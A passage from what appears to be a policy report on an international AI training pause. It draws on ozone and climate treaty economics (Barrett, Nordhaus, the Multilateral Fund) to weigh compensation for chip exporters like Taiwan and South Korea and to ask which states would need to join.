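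India's economic plans also assume that its technology industry will grow with AI. NITI Aayog wants the industry's revenue to rise from about $265 billion to between $750 billion and $850 billion by 2035. That would take growth of 11 or 12 percent a year, more than twice the present rate. A pause might spare Indian programmers some competition from better models, but it would not produce that kind of growth. The growth would have to come from installing existing AI for clients, which already earns the industry at least $10 billion to $12 billion a year, according to Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026).

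Applying the same ceiling to every country would address much of the complaint about access, but a poor country would still need chips and electricity to run the permitted models, or help from richer countries to pay for them.

### Who has the least protection?

Poor countries could suffer more than rich ones from an AI disaster, even one that began far away. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. In 2022 Costa Rica, a middle-income country, declared a national emergency after criminals disabled its tax and customs systems. Neither attack needed AI. Countries with few security specialists would struggle against the swarms of AI agents that Amodei worries about. Poor countries also have less money to repair the damage or support people who lose their income.

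Low-income countries might also wait longest for protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in these countries had received a dose, compared with about three quarters in rich ones. Companies that develop AI tools for network defense, or treatments for an engineered disease, would probably serve their home countries and best customers first.

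The earlier formula for net cost shows how this could change a government's decision. In the World Bank's first scenario, AI eventually raises income by 9 percent in a rich country and by 4 percent in a poor country that gets half the boost. Suppose half of each gain depends on models not yet trained. A two-year delay then costs the rich country about 9 percent of one year's income and the poor country about 4 percent. If a disaster would cost either country half a year's income, the rich country gains from the pause only if it lowers the probability of that disaster by more than 18 percentage points. For the poor country, the threshold is 8 points. If the disaster would cost the poor country a full year's income because it has so little protection, the threshold falls to 4 points.

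This argument for a pause has two weaknesses. First, 4 percent of income means more to a family living on $3 a day than 9 percent does to a well-off one, and in a poor country the delay could also cause deaths that income figures leave out. Second, the benefit is uncertain and may be years away, while a health minister can count the children who die of malaria this year. A government could accept that AI is dangerous and still give malaria priority, particularly if it has no say over how the United States and China would use the extra time.

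## What do climate and ozone treaties show about uneven costs?

Countries have usually joined environmental treaties when complying was cheap for them, and stayed out or left when it was expensive. Nearly every country joined the ozone treaty, because replacing the banned chemicals cost little and countries outside the treaty risked losing trade. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not threaten outsiders' trade, and the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. An AI pause would be more vulnerable to countries staying out than Kyoto was, because one capable country outside it could undo much of what the others achieved.

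### Barrett's three-country treaty

No higher authority can force a state to join a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers keeping it to leaving. Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties can do little when many countries share a problem. He used a simple model to explain why in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

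Each country decides whether to hold back from a harmful activity such as pollution. A country that holds back pays an abatement cost of c and gives every country a benefit of d, including those that do not hold back. When z countries hold back, each of them gains dz − c and every other country gains dz. The table uses c = 8 and d = 3.

| Countries holding back | Net gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider |
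|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |

Three countries can sustain this treaty. If one leaves, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they stop as well. The country that left then gets nothing instead of 1. A fourth country would rather not join, since it gets 9 outside the treaty and would get only 4 as a member. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c / d, which is 2.67 here.

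Members of a larger treaty can't credibly threaten to abandon it if one of them leaves, because they would still gain by continuing. With 100 members, each would gain 292. If one left, the other 99 would still gain 289 each by continuing.

Treaties among many countries are therefore easiest to sustain when they improve least on what countries would do without them. If all 150 countries in the example held back, each would gain 442, but only three will hold back. Barrett also gives a case with c = 149 and d = 1, where all 150 countries join but each gains only 1.

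If one of the three members has a cost of 10 instead of 8, it loses 1 by taking part, so it won't join without payment. The other two gain 1 each if it joins and nothing if it doesn't, so together they can pay it up to 2. If each pays 0.6, the high-cost member gains 0.2 and the other two keep 0.4 each. If its cost rises above 11, the other two can no longer cover its loss and the treaty fails. The high-cost member can demand payment only if the others need it to join. If a fourth country with a cost of 8 were available, they would recruit that country instead.

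Payments can rescue a treaty in this way, but they can't easily add members to it. A fourth country would want at least 5 to join, and the other three could afford that because its restraint is worth 9 to them. But with four members, any of the original three could leave, let the others continue, and collect 9 without paying anyone. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) therefore finds that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain.

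### Pushers, draggers and the rest

Barrett's model mostly treats countries as identical. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta's 1994 theory instead predicts each country's position from how badly the environmental problem would hurt it and how much it would cost the country to help solve the problem.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
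| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Countries known as "pushers" demand strict rules, while "draggers" resist them. "Bystanders" could afford strict rules but have little reason to want them, and "intermediates" want protection but would find it expensive.

The theory's predictions were most accurate for ozone, where *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) found that they largely held. The United States and West Germany fit less well. The theory classed them as an intermediate and a dragger respectively, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. The theory was less accurate for acid rain. In 1985, 21 European and North American countries agreed to cut their sulfur pollution by 30 percent, but the theory explained only the pushers' behavior well. Most countries in the other three groups did little.

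In a 1995 test on climate policy, the political scientist Ian Rowlands used a theory with two variables to predict which of three responses each country would have. The predictions were right for 11 of 24 countries, compared with about eight expected from random guessing. This modest success suggests that other factors also matter a good deal. In interviews about climate policy in five rich countries, people in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan pointed to the convictions of particular political leaders.

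States can also move from one group to another. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it was damaging their own forests, though the pollution itself may have changed little. Cheaper technology similarly shifted countries' positions on ozone, and those that hoped to sell the cleaner technology favored stricter rules.

### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

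The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been nearly $1.4 trillion for the same cost. Under Barrett's model, it therefore had no reason to free-ride on other countries' cuts.

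Sunstein (2008) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because Kyoto offered it a much worse balance of costs and benefits. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the country $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. Britain, by contrast, was reluctant to limit CFCs but later supported limits on greenhouse gases, as Orszag and Dinan note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008).

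Low costs only partly explain the Montreal Protocol's success. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. Poorer countries got more time to comply and financial help from a fund. Members also agreed not to trade with outsiders in CFCs or in products containing them. They never had to carry out this threat, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). Outsiders believed the threat because a trade ban would also have protected members by stopping factories from moving abroad and selling CFCs back to them. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that the treaty started with 24 countries and that every UN member later ratified it.

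The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission caps for industrialized countries for 2008 to 2012. The caps looked fairly similar, but some were harder to meet than others. Barrett compares each country's cap with its actual emissions in 2005, excluding forests and land use, with both measured relative to a base year, usually 1990.

| | Kyoto cap | Emissions in 2005 | Distance from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
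| Canada | −6% | +25% | 31 points above |
| United States | −7% | +16% | 23 points above |
| Japan | −6% | +7% | 13 points above |
| European Community | −8% | −1.5% | 6.5 points above |
| Britain | −12.5% | −15% | 2 points below |
| Russia | 0% | −29% | 29 points below |
| Ukraine | 0% | −55% | 55 points below |

In July 1997, months before diplomats finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 against this kind of treaty, and President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol in March 2001 (*Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto*, 2004). The senators objected to any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or set no limits for developing countries. China and India joined, but the protocol did not require them to cut emissions.

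Russia's emissions had fallen because its economy collapsed after 1990, so its cap under the Kyoto Protocol left it with about 860 million tons of spare permits a year, more than four times Canada's shortfall. Canada could have complied by buying some of them, but the purchase would not have cut emissions. In December 2011 the Canadian government said that staying in the treaty would cost about C$14 billion, and Canada left a year later, just before the first period ended. The penalty for missing a cap was too weak to keep Canada in. A country had to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, under its next cap, but it could bargain for a generous cap or refuse one.

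The Kyoto Protocol had some success. All 36 countries that remained bound by their emissions caps to the end of 2012 complied, nine of them with the help of permits, but compliance was cheap for most of them.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 got nearly every country to join by letting each choose its own target. Countries report on their progress, and the main penalty for falling behind is embarrassment. But a country with high costs can promise less, and the combined promises fall short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C even if every country kept its promises. An AI agreement in which each state chose its own training limit would probably have the same weakness.

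The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, although it was free to set a target that cost it almost nothing. Low costs are evidently not enough to keep a government in an agreement if it doubts the danger or dislikes being a member.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus argues that both climate agreements are weak because they are voluntary, which lets countries free-ride (*How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords*, Foreign Affairs, 2020). As an alternative, his *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes a club whose members each keep a carbon price of at least, say, $25 per ton. To make staying out expensive, members would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers, regardless of how much carbon a product contains.

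Nordhaus tested the idea with a model of 15 countries and regions. In one example, the carbon price is $25, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States must decide whether to join. The figures are yearly gains or losses.

| | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

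All of the $35.5 billion comes from tariffs on countries that haven't joined, so the total would shrink as they joined. By then, though, a country that stayed out would face tariffs from almost every other country.

Nordhaus tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and no region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to secure all the gains from worldwide cooperation, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff. A very strict AI pause could fail in the same way if the countries with the highest costs accepted the penalty instead of joining the treaty.

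Uneven costs affected how often each country joined. Canada took part in 88 percent of the combinations that included a tariff, the European Union in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and India in 53 percent. South Africa took part least often, in 45 percent, because it emits a lot of carbon for each dollar it produces and would face high costs whether or not it joined.

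These results depend on outsiders not retaliating. China answered US tariffs with its own in 2018, and Barrett warns that using heavy trade penalties to enforce an agreement that others consider unfair could start a trade war. Nobody has tried Nordhaus's version. The Climate Club that the G7 countries launched has no tariff on outsiders. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a surcharge of up to 10 percent on most imports from nonmembers, with further tariffs on carbon-intensive goods.

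The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol is probably a better model for an AI treaty than a general tariff. If members refused to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, they would slow the training that the treaty was meant to stop, which makes the threat easier to believe. The ban would work poorly against a country that makes its own chips, and the countries that sell chips would lose even more orders.

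### How an AI pause differs

Emissions cuts help even when only some countries make them. If countries that produce 60 percent of the world's emissions cut them by half and the rest change nothing, the total falls by 30 percent. An AI pause that only some countries join might achieve much less. Suppose the second most advanced country is eight months behind the leader and doesn't join. If it keeps up its pace, it will build a dangerous system eight months later than the leader would have, no matter how many other countries have joined.

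That example assumes that the danger comes from any developer reaching a certain level of AI. If it comes from careless developers instead, a partial pause helps more. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 41 percent. If four of them pause, it falls to 10 percent.

When a treaty needs every capable country, the one with the highest cost can block it. Suppose a pause works only if three particular countries join. It is worth 9 to each and costs them 2, 4 and 10. The third country would lose 1, so it refuses and the others get nothing. In a climate treaty, the other two could have gone ahead without it, as Europe and Japan did without the United States. But no country can free-ride on a treaty that fails without it. If the third country's cost were 8, all three would want to join, provided each expected the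 others to join.

The prospect of military advantage makes it much harder for countries to trust each other to comply. A country that secretly burns more coal than it promised gets cheaper electricity, but one that secretly keeps training AI might get weapons its rivals can't match. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 if both keep a pause, but a country that keeps it while the other cheats loses 6. Joining then makes sense only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to comply, because at two thirds the expected gain (2/3 × 3) equals the expected loss (1/3 × 6). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a related danger that, without an agreement, competition between states leads them to neglect safety.

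Barrett's three-country treaty holds together because members can see when one of them stops holding back and can respond. Members of an AI pause could not respond to a training run they hadn't noticed. An outsider's progress could also give them a legal reason to leave. International law lets a state withdraw from a treaty after certain fundamental changes of circumstances, and Finke thinks this would probably cover an outsider with a realistic chance of building better AI than the members have. A country that kept making CFCs would have harmed the ozone layer, but it would not have threatened to overpower other countries.

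States also disagree more about the danger from AI than they did about ozone. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to a strong scientific consensus and a harm that people could easily grasp, skin cancer. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI and how soon that could happen. In the earlier example of net cost, a pause cost one country 2 percent of a year's income but was worth 5 percent, because it lowered the risk of a disaster by ten percentage points. Another government with the same cost might think the pause lowers the risk by only one point, worth 0.5 percent, and refuse to join unless it was paid at least the remaining 1.5 percent.

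In 1987, while scientists were still working out what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments signed a treaty that required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, members agreed in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. An AI pause could also begin with loose limits and tighten as evidence grows. But scientists could measure the ozone hole years before most of the harm it would have caused, and there may be no such clear warning with AI.

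## Could the countries that lose most be compensated?

Full compensation for a strict halt would probably cost too much. Covering the losses of Taiwan and South Korea would take about $190 billion a year, roughly 800 times the budget of the fund that helps developing countries phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. Compensation for a mild slowdown, at about $12 billion a year, looks affordable. For anything stricter, temporary payments and rules that keep chip orders coming are more realistic than full compensation.

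### How the ozone fund works

The members of the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund in 1991. Rich countries pay into it roughly in proportion to their UN dues. The money goes to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person when the treaty took effect for them, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). China and India joined the treaty only after rich countries had promised this help.

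The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes new equipment, patents, retraining and more expensive raw materials. It also includes the cost of plants that close early or stand idle, if nothing replaces them. Reviewers subtract any savings, check that nobody claims the same cost twice, and ask whether the old plant has another use. The Fund covers recurring costs only for a transition period.

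Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $1 million on equipment and $100,000 on retraining. The new chemical costs an extra $150,000 a year, which the Fund covers for two years, and the new equipment saves $50,000 a year in electricity over the same period. The agreed cost is $1 million + $100,000 + $300,000 − $100,000 = $1.3 million. The list doesn't include lost profits, but the factory doesn't need them covered because it can go on selling refrigerators. A company that makes memory for AI training may have nothing equally valuable to sell instead.

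The Multilateral Fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion by 2025, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The countries it supports have phased out about 510,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much each one damages the ozone layer, at a cost of roughly $8,800 a tonne. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the world has phased out 99.5 percent of these substances. Cheap substitutes and the threat of trade bans also contributed to the phase-out.

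Even this successful fund has trouble raising money. Every three years an expert panel estimates what developing countries need, and the members then negotiate a budget. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the panel put the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The other $360 million will be new contributions, down from about $526 million for 2024–2026 under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said the new budget did not match real needs. However, the Fund had not spent all the money it already had, which complicates that complaint.

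### Why Ecuador's oil proposal failed

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, half the revenue Ecuador expected to lose. The plan, called Yasuní-ITT, would have kept about 400 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the air for $9 a ton. When Correa gave up in August 2013, donors had contributed $13 million and pledged another $116 million, according to Americas Quarterly. Ecuador's fundraising team had spent $7.3 million.

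The price was below $12.50 a ton, the lowest carbon price Nordhaus tested for his climate club, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Contributions were voluntary, and a country that gave nothing would still have shared the climate benefit. The Multilateral Fund's donors, by contrast, had signed a treaty they expected to bring large benefits at home.

Donors also had reason to doubt that the oil would stay in the ground. Ecuador kept a "plan B" for drilling, and campaigners thought this had undermined trust, according to The Broker's *Why did the Yasuní-ITT initiative fail*. The UN Development Programme helped run the trust fund, but it could not stop a later government from drilling. Donors to an AI compensation fund would have similar doubts if a chip-producing country kept its training clusters ready to restart.

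### A bill for Taiwan and South Korea

The table shows estimated losses for Taiwan and South Korea, calculated by applying the earlier loss rates to economies of about $1.25 trillion and $2.3 trillion. It compares these losses with the Multilateral Fund's new budget, which averages $232 million a year, and with the $840 billion a year that American companies spend on data centers and their equipment.

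| | Taiwan | South Korea | Total per year | Multiple of the Fund's budget | Share of US AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated slowdown | $5 billion | $7 billion | $12 billion | 50 | 1.4% |
| Strict halt | $80 billion | $110 billion | $190 billion | 800 | 23% |
| First year, if chip purchases fall by two thirds | $190 billion | $275 billion | $465 billion | 2,000 | 55% |

All the funding the Multilateral Fund approved between 1991 and 2025 would cover about nine days of the $190 billion a year that Taiwan and South Korea would lose under a strict halt. Chip buyers would save more than enough to cover this loss, because they pay the full price of the chips and the $190 billion counts only the part that stays in those two countries. But much of the buyers' money would have come from lenders and shareholders, who have no reason to give it to foreign chip makers. Governments could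 more easily tax the AI companies that a pause protected from better rivals.

Compensation would cost less if the payments were phased out as factories and engineers moved to other work. If the payments started at $190 billion a year and fell by $38 billion each year, they would total $570 billion over five years, compared with $950 billion if they stayed at $190 billion.

Paying a country just enough to make joining worthwhile would be cheaper still. In the earlier example of net cost, the lower risk of a disaster was worth 5 percent of a year's income. If a one-year pause brought that benefit, South Korea would gain slightly even without payment, because its loss is 4.9 percent. Taiwan would need only 1.3 percent of GDP, or about $16 billion. But if a three-year pause tripled the losses without reducing the risk further, the two countries together would need about $400 billion.

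### Paying rich countries

Voters would ask why their taxes should go to people who are already well off. Income per person is around $45,000 in South Korea and $54,000 in Taiwan. Full compensation for a strict halt would cost about $3,400 a year per person in Taiwan, more than the average income in India. The total bill would be nearly as large as the roughly $212 billion in official aid that rich countries gave in 2024.

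Governments already struggle to justify aid to poor countries. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025). American taxpayers would also bear losses from a pause.

Some of the money would leave the countries it was meant for. Foreign investors own roughly 70 percent of TSMC, so a fund that replaced the company's lost profits would mostly compensate them, including many Americans. Payments to retrain workers or help local suppliers would be easier to defend.

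Compensating Taiwan would also be diplomatically difficult because it is not a UN member. It could not join the Montreal Protocol, though it followed the protocol's rules. China would object to any fund that treated Taiwan as a state, but paying Taiwanese companies through commercial contracts could avoid that dispute.

The best argument for paying rich countries is that the payment buys cooperation other countries need, rather than providing aid. Correa said of the oil plan, "We weren't asking for charity" (PBS, 2013). The case for paying a country therefore depends on how much its refusal would damage the treaty. That argument may persuade negotiators more easily than voters.

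### What could countries get instead of cash?

Nobody appears to have published a plan for a fund to compensate countries that lose from an AI pause. Scher and colleagues propose attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using sanctions if those offers are not enough. Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed proposals for AI agreements made since 2023, describe incentives such as joint research, shared AI resources and access to trade, but no cash for countries that lose exports.

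The closest idea is a global fund, discussed by Dennis and colleagues, that AI developers and the leading AI states would pay into. It would spread AI's profits, mainly to poorer countries. In one version, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. That version would work badly as compensation for a pause, because the dividends would probably shrink just when chip exporters needed help.

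Countries can spend cash on anything, so Dennis and colleagues think they may value it more than goods or services worth the same amount. For a chip exporter, though, guaranteed purchases of its chips would keep factories open and engineers employed. But if the buyers had no permitted use for the chips, they would be building a stockpile that could be used once the pause ended.

A price guarantee would avoid creating that stockpile. Suppose a fund guarantees $40 for a standard memory chip that sold for $51 in November 2026, and the market price falls to $25. The fund pays the manufacturer $15 a chip. It covers only a fixed number of chips, so that manufacturers can't gain by overproducing. This would suit South Korea better than Taiwan, because South Korea's chip earnings have risen mainly through higher prices.

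Letting companies expand inference would cost governments little. A treaty could also require companies to seal their idle training chips, so that they had to buy new ones as inference grew. If inference doubled, as in the earlier example, sealing the idle chips would reduce the first-year fall in purchases from two thirds to 40 percent. That would save Taiwan and South Korea about $180 billion in the first year, based on the high estimates for both. AI companies and their customers would pay for this, and the extra inference could speed up AI research.

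The right to make chips at all could be worth something to treaty members. *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty points out that members could manufacture monitored chips without other states acting to stop them. This gives countries a reason to join, but it doesn't replace lost sales.

Shared access to AI models would do little for the main chip exporters, where people can already buy the best models. A free $20-a-month subscription for every South Korean would be worth at most about $12 billion a year, compared with a loss of $110 billion under a strict halt. Free access would matter more in low-income countries, where Dennis and colleagues calculate that such a subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in January 2025.

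Access to cloud computing is easy to adjust or withdraw, so providers could make it conditional on complying with the treaty. They could also check that customers weren't using the chips for forbidden training. But the same control would let a powerful state pressure a weaker one. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could end up more vulnerable if it planned around promised benefits and then lost them. Sharing AI technology could also narrow a lagging country's gap with the leaders and so encourage it to race, which would be dangerous if the pause collapsed.

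Joint research would give smaller countries a say in how AI develops. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international project that would share the benefits of advanced AI among its members. A strict pause would rule out much of the project's work, though it could allow a joint AI safety laboratory. Such a laboratory might help a country keep some of its best researchers, but it would employ far fewer people than the chip industry.

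Taiwan might value a credible US promise of defense more than any of these benefits, though China would almost certainly object. Long-term contracts that guarantee chip orders could help a little. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on chips could deepen America's interest in Taiwan's security, and these contracts would preserve some of that interest during a pause.

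### What if the boom would have ended anyway?

A compensation fund should cover only the losses that the pause causes, but nobody can observe how the chip market would have developed without it. Researchers often estimate a policy's effect by comparing a country that adopted it with one that didn't, which would be impossible if the pause were global. Exporters would blame the treaty for every lost order, while the governments paying them would argue that the boom was already ending.

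The best reply is probably to fix the payments in advance, using forecasts that central banks and research firms published before talks began, when they had no compensation claim to support. The fund could then reduce the payments to reflect the chance of a crash. If that chance is one in three, the bill for a strict halt falls from $190 billion to about $127 billion a year. Some countries would receive too much and others too little, but they would not have to argue every year about what would have happened without the pause.

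### Inflated claims and new factories

Governments that expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate their losses and play down the benefit of a lower risk of disaster. South Korea and Taiwan could both claim for the same memory chips unless the fund counted only the value added in each country. An independent panel could check claims against tax and customs records. If the total budget were fixed, each country would also have a reason to challenge the others' claims.

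Even so, disputes would continue. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/18* records that India and Malaysia proposed changes to the Multilateral Fund's list of payable costs in the 1990s. That list mostly covers expenses that can be checked against a bill, such as machines and training. Lost chip sales would be much harder to check.

The prospect of compensation could also lead companies to build too many factories before a pause. Suppose a new factory would earn a company $12 billion without a pause and lose it $15 billion with one, and both outcomes are equally likely. The company would expect to lose $1.5 billion on average, so it wouldn't build. A fund that covered 80 percent of the loss would turn this into an expected gain of $4.5 billion, which would give the company a reason to build.

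Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol. Factories, mostly in China and India, earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more of it to earn credits for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

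The Multilateral Fund's executive committee dealt with this problem by refusing to pay for converting production capacity that companies had installed after July 25, 1995. An AI treaty could likewise set a cut-off date before talks began. An early date would exclude many new plants in Taiwan, where companies are still expanding quickly. It would matter less in South Korea, where prices have risen more than output. As a compromise, the treaty could include plants that companies had signed contracts to build by the cut-off date.

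### Broken promises on both sides

A country could accept compensation and then break the treaty. Paying in yearly installments, after each inspection, would reduce that risk. Suppose South Korea is due $20 billion a year for five years, and could earn $30 billion by secretly supplying a forbidden project. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of discovering this and stopping the payments, the expected loss from cheating at the start is $50 billion, more than the country would earn. In the last year only $20 billion is left, so the expected loss falls to $10 billion and cheating becomes worthwhile.

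The fund could prevent this by holding back $12 billion of each payment until the end. South Korea would then still have $68 billion to lose in the final year, and its expected loss from cheating would be $34 billion. Payments like these would give exporters a material reason to comply. Finke expects the great powers to have few such reasons, and thinks their main reason to keep to a limit on training would be concern for their reputation.

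The countries that pay could break their promises too. New contributions to the Multilateral Fund are about to fall by almost a third. A government asked to shrink its most valuable industry would want more security than an annual vote in the US Congress. The payers could deposit several years' money with an international institution, which would release part of it after each successful inspection. Purchase contracts that courts can enforce would also be harder to abandon than an aid budget. But no deposit could cover an indefinite pause, so exporters would probably demand the right to leave the agreement if the money stopped.

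## Which states must join, and what would each decide?

A pause could probably hold today with six members. The United States and China train the frontier models, while Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the chips or supply the machines and materials needed to make them. The Netherlands was the only one of the six to sign either the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI or the November declaration in Paris at launch, and neither document includes a request for a pause. At the United Nations that September, governments' positions on controlling AI matched their beliefs about the danger somewhat better than they matched their economic exposure.

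### The smallest coalition

A pause without the United States or China would leave at least one country free to build the systems the pause was meant to prevent. Other countries are well behind, and the earlier estimates imply that only 10 to 18 percent of the world's AI compute is located in them. OpenAI alone had 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, so the rest of the world has roughly enough chips for one leading developer. But those chips are spread over dozens of countries, and American cloud companies control many of them.

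Other states matter because they can block supply. In principle, the two leaders would need only one of the four suppliers to join. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, and an American one, Micron, so the United States, China and South Korea could keep it from everyone else. But smugglers would then face only one barrier, and Taiwan could sell outsiders processors that use ordinary memory. If all four suppliers joined, an outsider would have to get around several countries' refusals to sell.

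The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India could host developers who wanted to escape the limits. These countries would not have to sign before a pause began, because members could refuse to sell them new chips. Inspectors would still have to reach them soon, since a 200-megawatt site full of H100 chips could finish a very large training run in little over a week.

In the July 2026 paper on how AI agreements should end, Finke assumes a different coalition, made up of NATO's members and China. This coalition includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. It would have to control most of the world's chips through US export rules, which already cover foreign factories that use American technology.

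### Why the biggest losers would also be enforcers

Taiwan and South Korea could each lose about 5 or 6 percent of GDP a year under a strict halt, and enforcement would depend on the factories that lost orders refusing to sell to forbidden buyers. Losing those orders would make forbidden sales more tempting. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells legally for $30,000, and a forbidden buyer offers $40,000. A factory with a full order book gains only $10,000 by diverting a chip to that buyer, while a factory with idle machines gains $30,000 by making an extra one. Guaranteed orders for permitted chips would therefore help enforce the pause as well as compensate the exporters.

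These exporters have bargaining power because they are hard to replace, but the United States has plenty of power over them too. Taiwan and South Korea depend on it for defense, and their chip makers use American tools and software. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China under American pressure and without publicly announced compensation. This shows that suppliers can accept losses to please an ally. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a pause, because ASML and its Japanese rivals could still sell to everyone else while demand was rising.

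### A rule for joining

A state i would join if its gains from joining exceeded its costs:

Δpᵢ × Dᵢ + Sᵢ + Pᵢ > Lᵢ + Rᵢ

As in the earlier formula for net cost, D is the damage a disaster would do to the country and L is the country's economic loss. Here Δp is how much this one country's joining lowers the probability of a disaster, given what the others do. S is any side payment, P is the value of the penalties the country avoids by joining, and R is the strategic cost, such as a lost lead or greater dependence on a rival.

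Suppose a pause lowers the probability of a disaster by ten percentage points if both the United States and China join, and does nothing if only one does. A disaster would cost either country half a year's income, and joining costs each of them 2 percent of a year's income. If China expects the United States to join, it will join too, because the lower risk is worth 5 percent of a year's income to it. If it expects the United States to stay out, it will also stay out, because joining would cost 2 percent and leave the risk unchanged. American leaders face the same choice, so both countries could join or both could stay out.

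A smaller state's membership would do less to reduce the risk. If the UAE's membership lowers the probability by only 0.2 points, that reduction is worth 0.1 percent of national income to the UAE. If joining costs 1 percent, it would join only if payments and avoided penalties were worth more than 0.9 percent. The two leaders would therefore decide mostly on risk and rivalry, while most other states would decide on the payments and penalties that members offered or threatened.

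The table applies the rule to six cases. "Stated" means officials have said it publicly, and "Inferred" means it follows from the estimates and arguments in earlier sections.

| | Main cost | Main gain | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its lead over China (stated) | Lower risk of an AI disaster (inferred) | Proof that China has stopped too (inferred); the government now rejects any pause (stated) |
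| China | Slower progress toward the frontier (inferred) | The US lead stops growing (inferred) | A framework with broad consensus (stated); equal limits and fewer export controls (inferred from its complaints) |
| Taiwan | Up to about 6% of GDP a year in chip income (inferred) | Less reason for China to attack during an AI race (inferred) | Guaranteed chip orders and US security assurances (inferred) |
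| European Union | Later access to better models (inferred) | Lower risk, and a chance to catch up (inferred) | A common ceiling that Washington accepts (inferred) |
| UAE | Lower value of its AI shares and data centers (inferred) | Continued access to US chips and protection (inferred) | The United States joins first (inferred) |
| India | Less growth in its technology industry (inferred) | Slower automation of outsourced work (inferred) | The same ceiling for everyone (inferred); wider access to AI (stated as a general aim) |

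Taiwan's row lists no policy because its government has apparently not said what it would want from a pause. The UAE has signed an appeal for testing frontier models, but that is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit on training them.

### When costs grow during a pause

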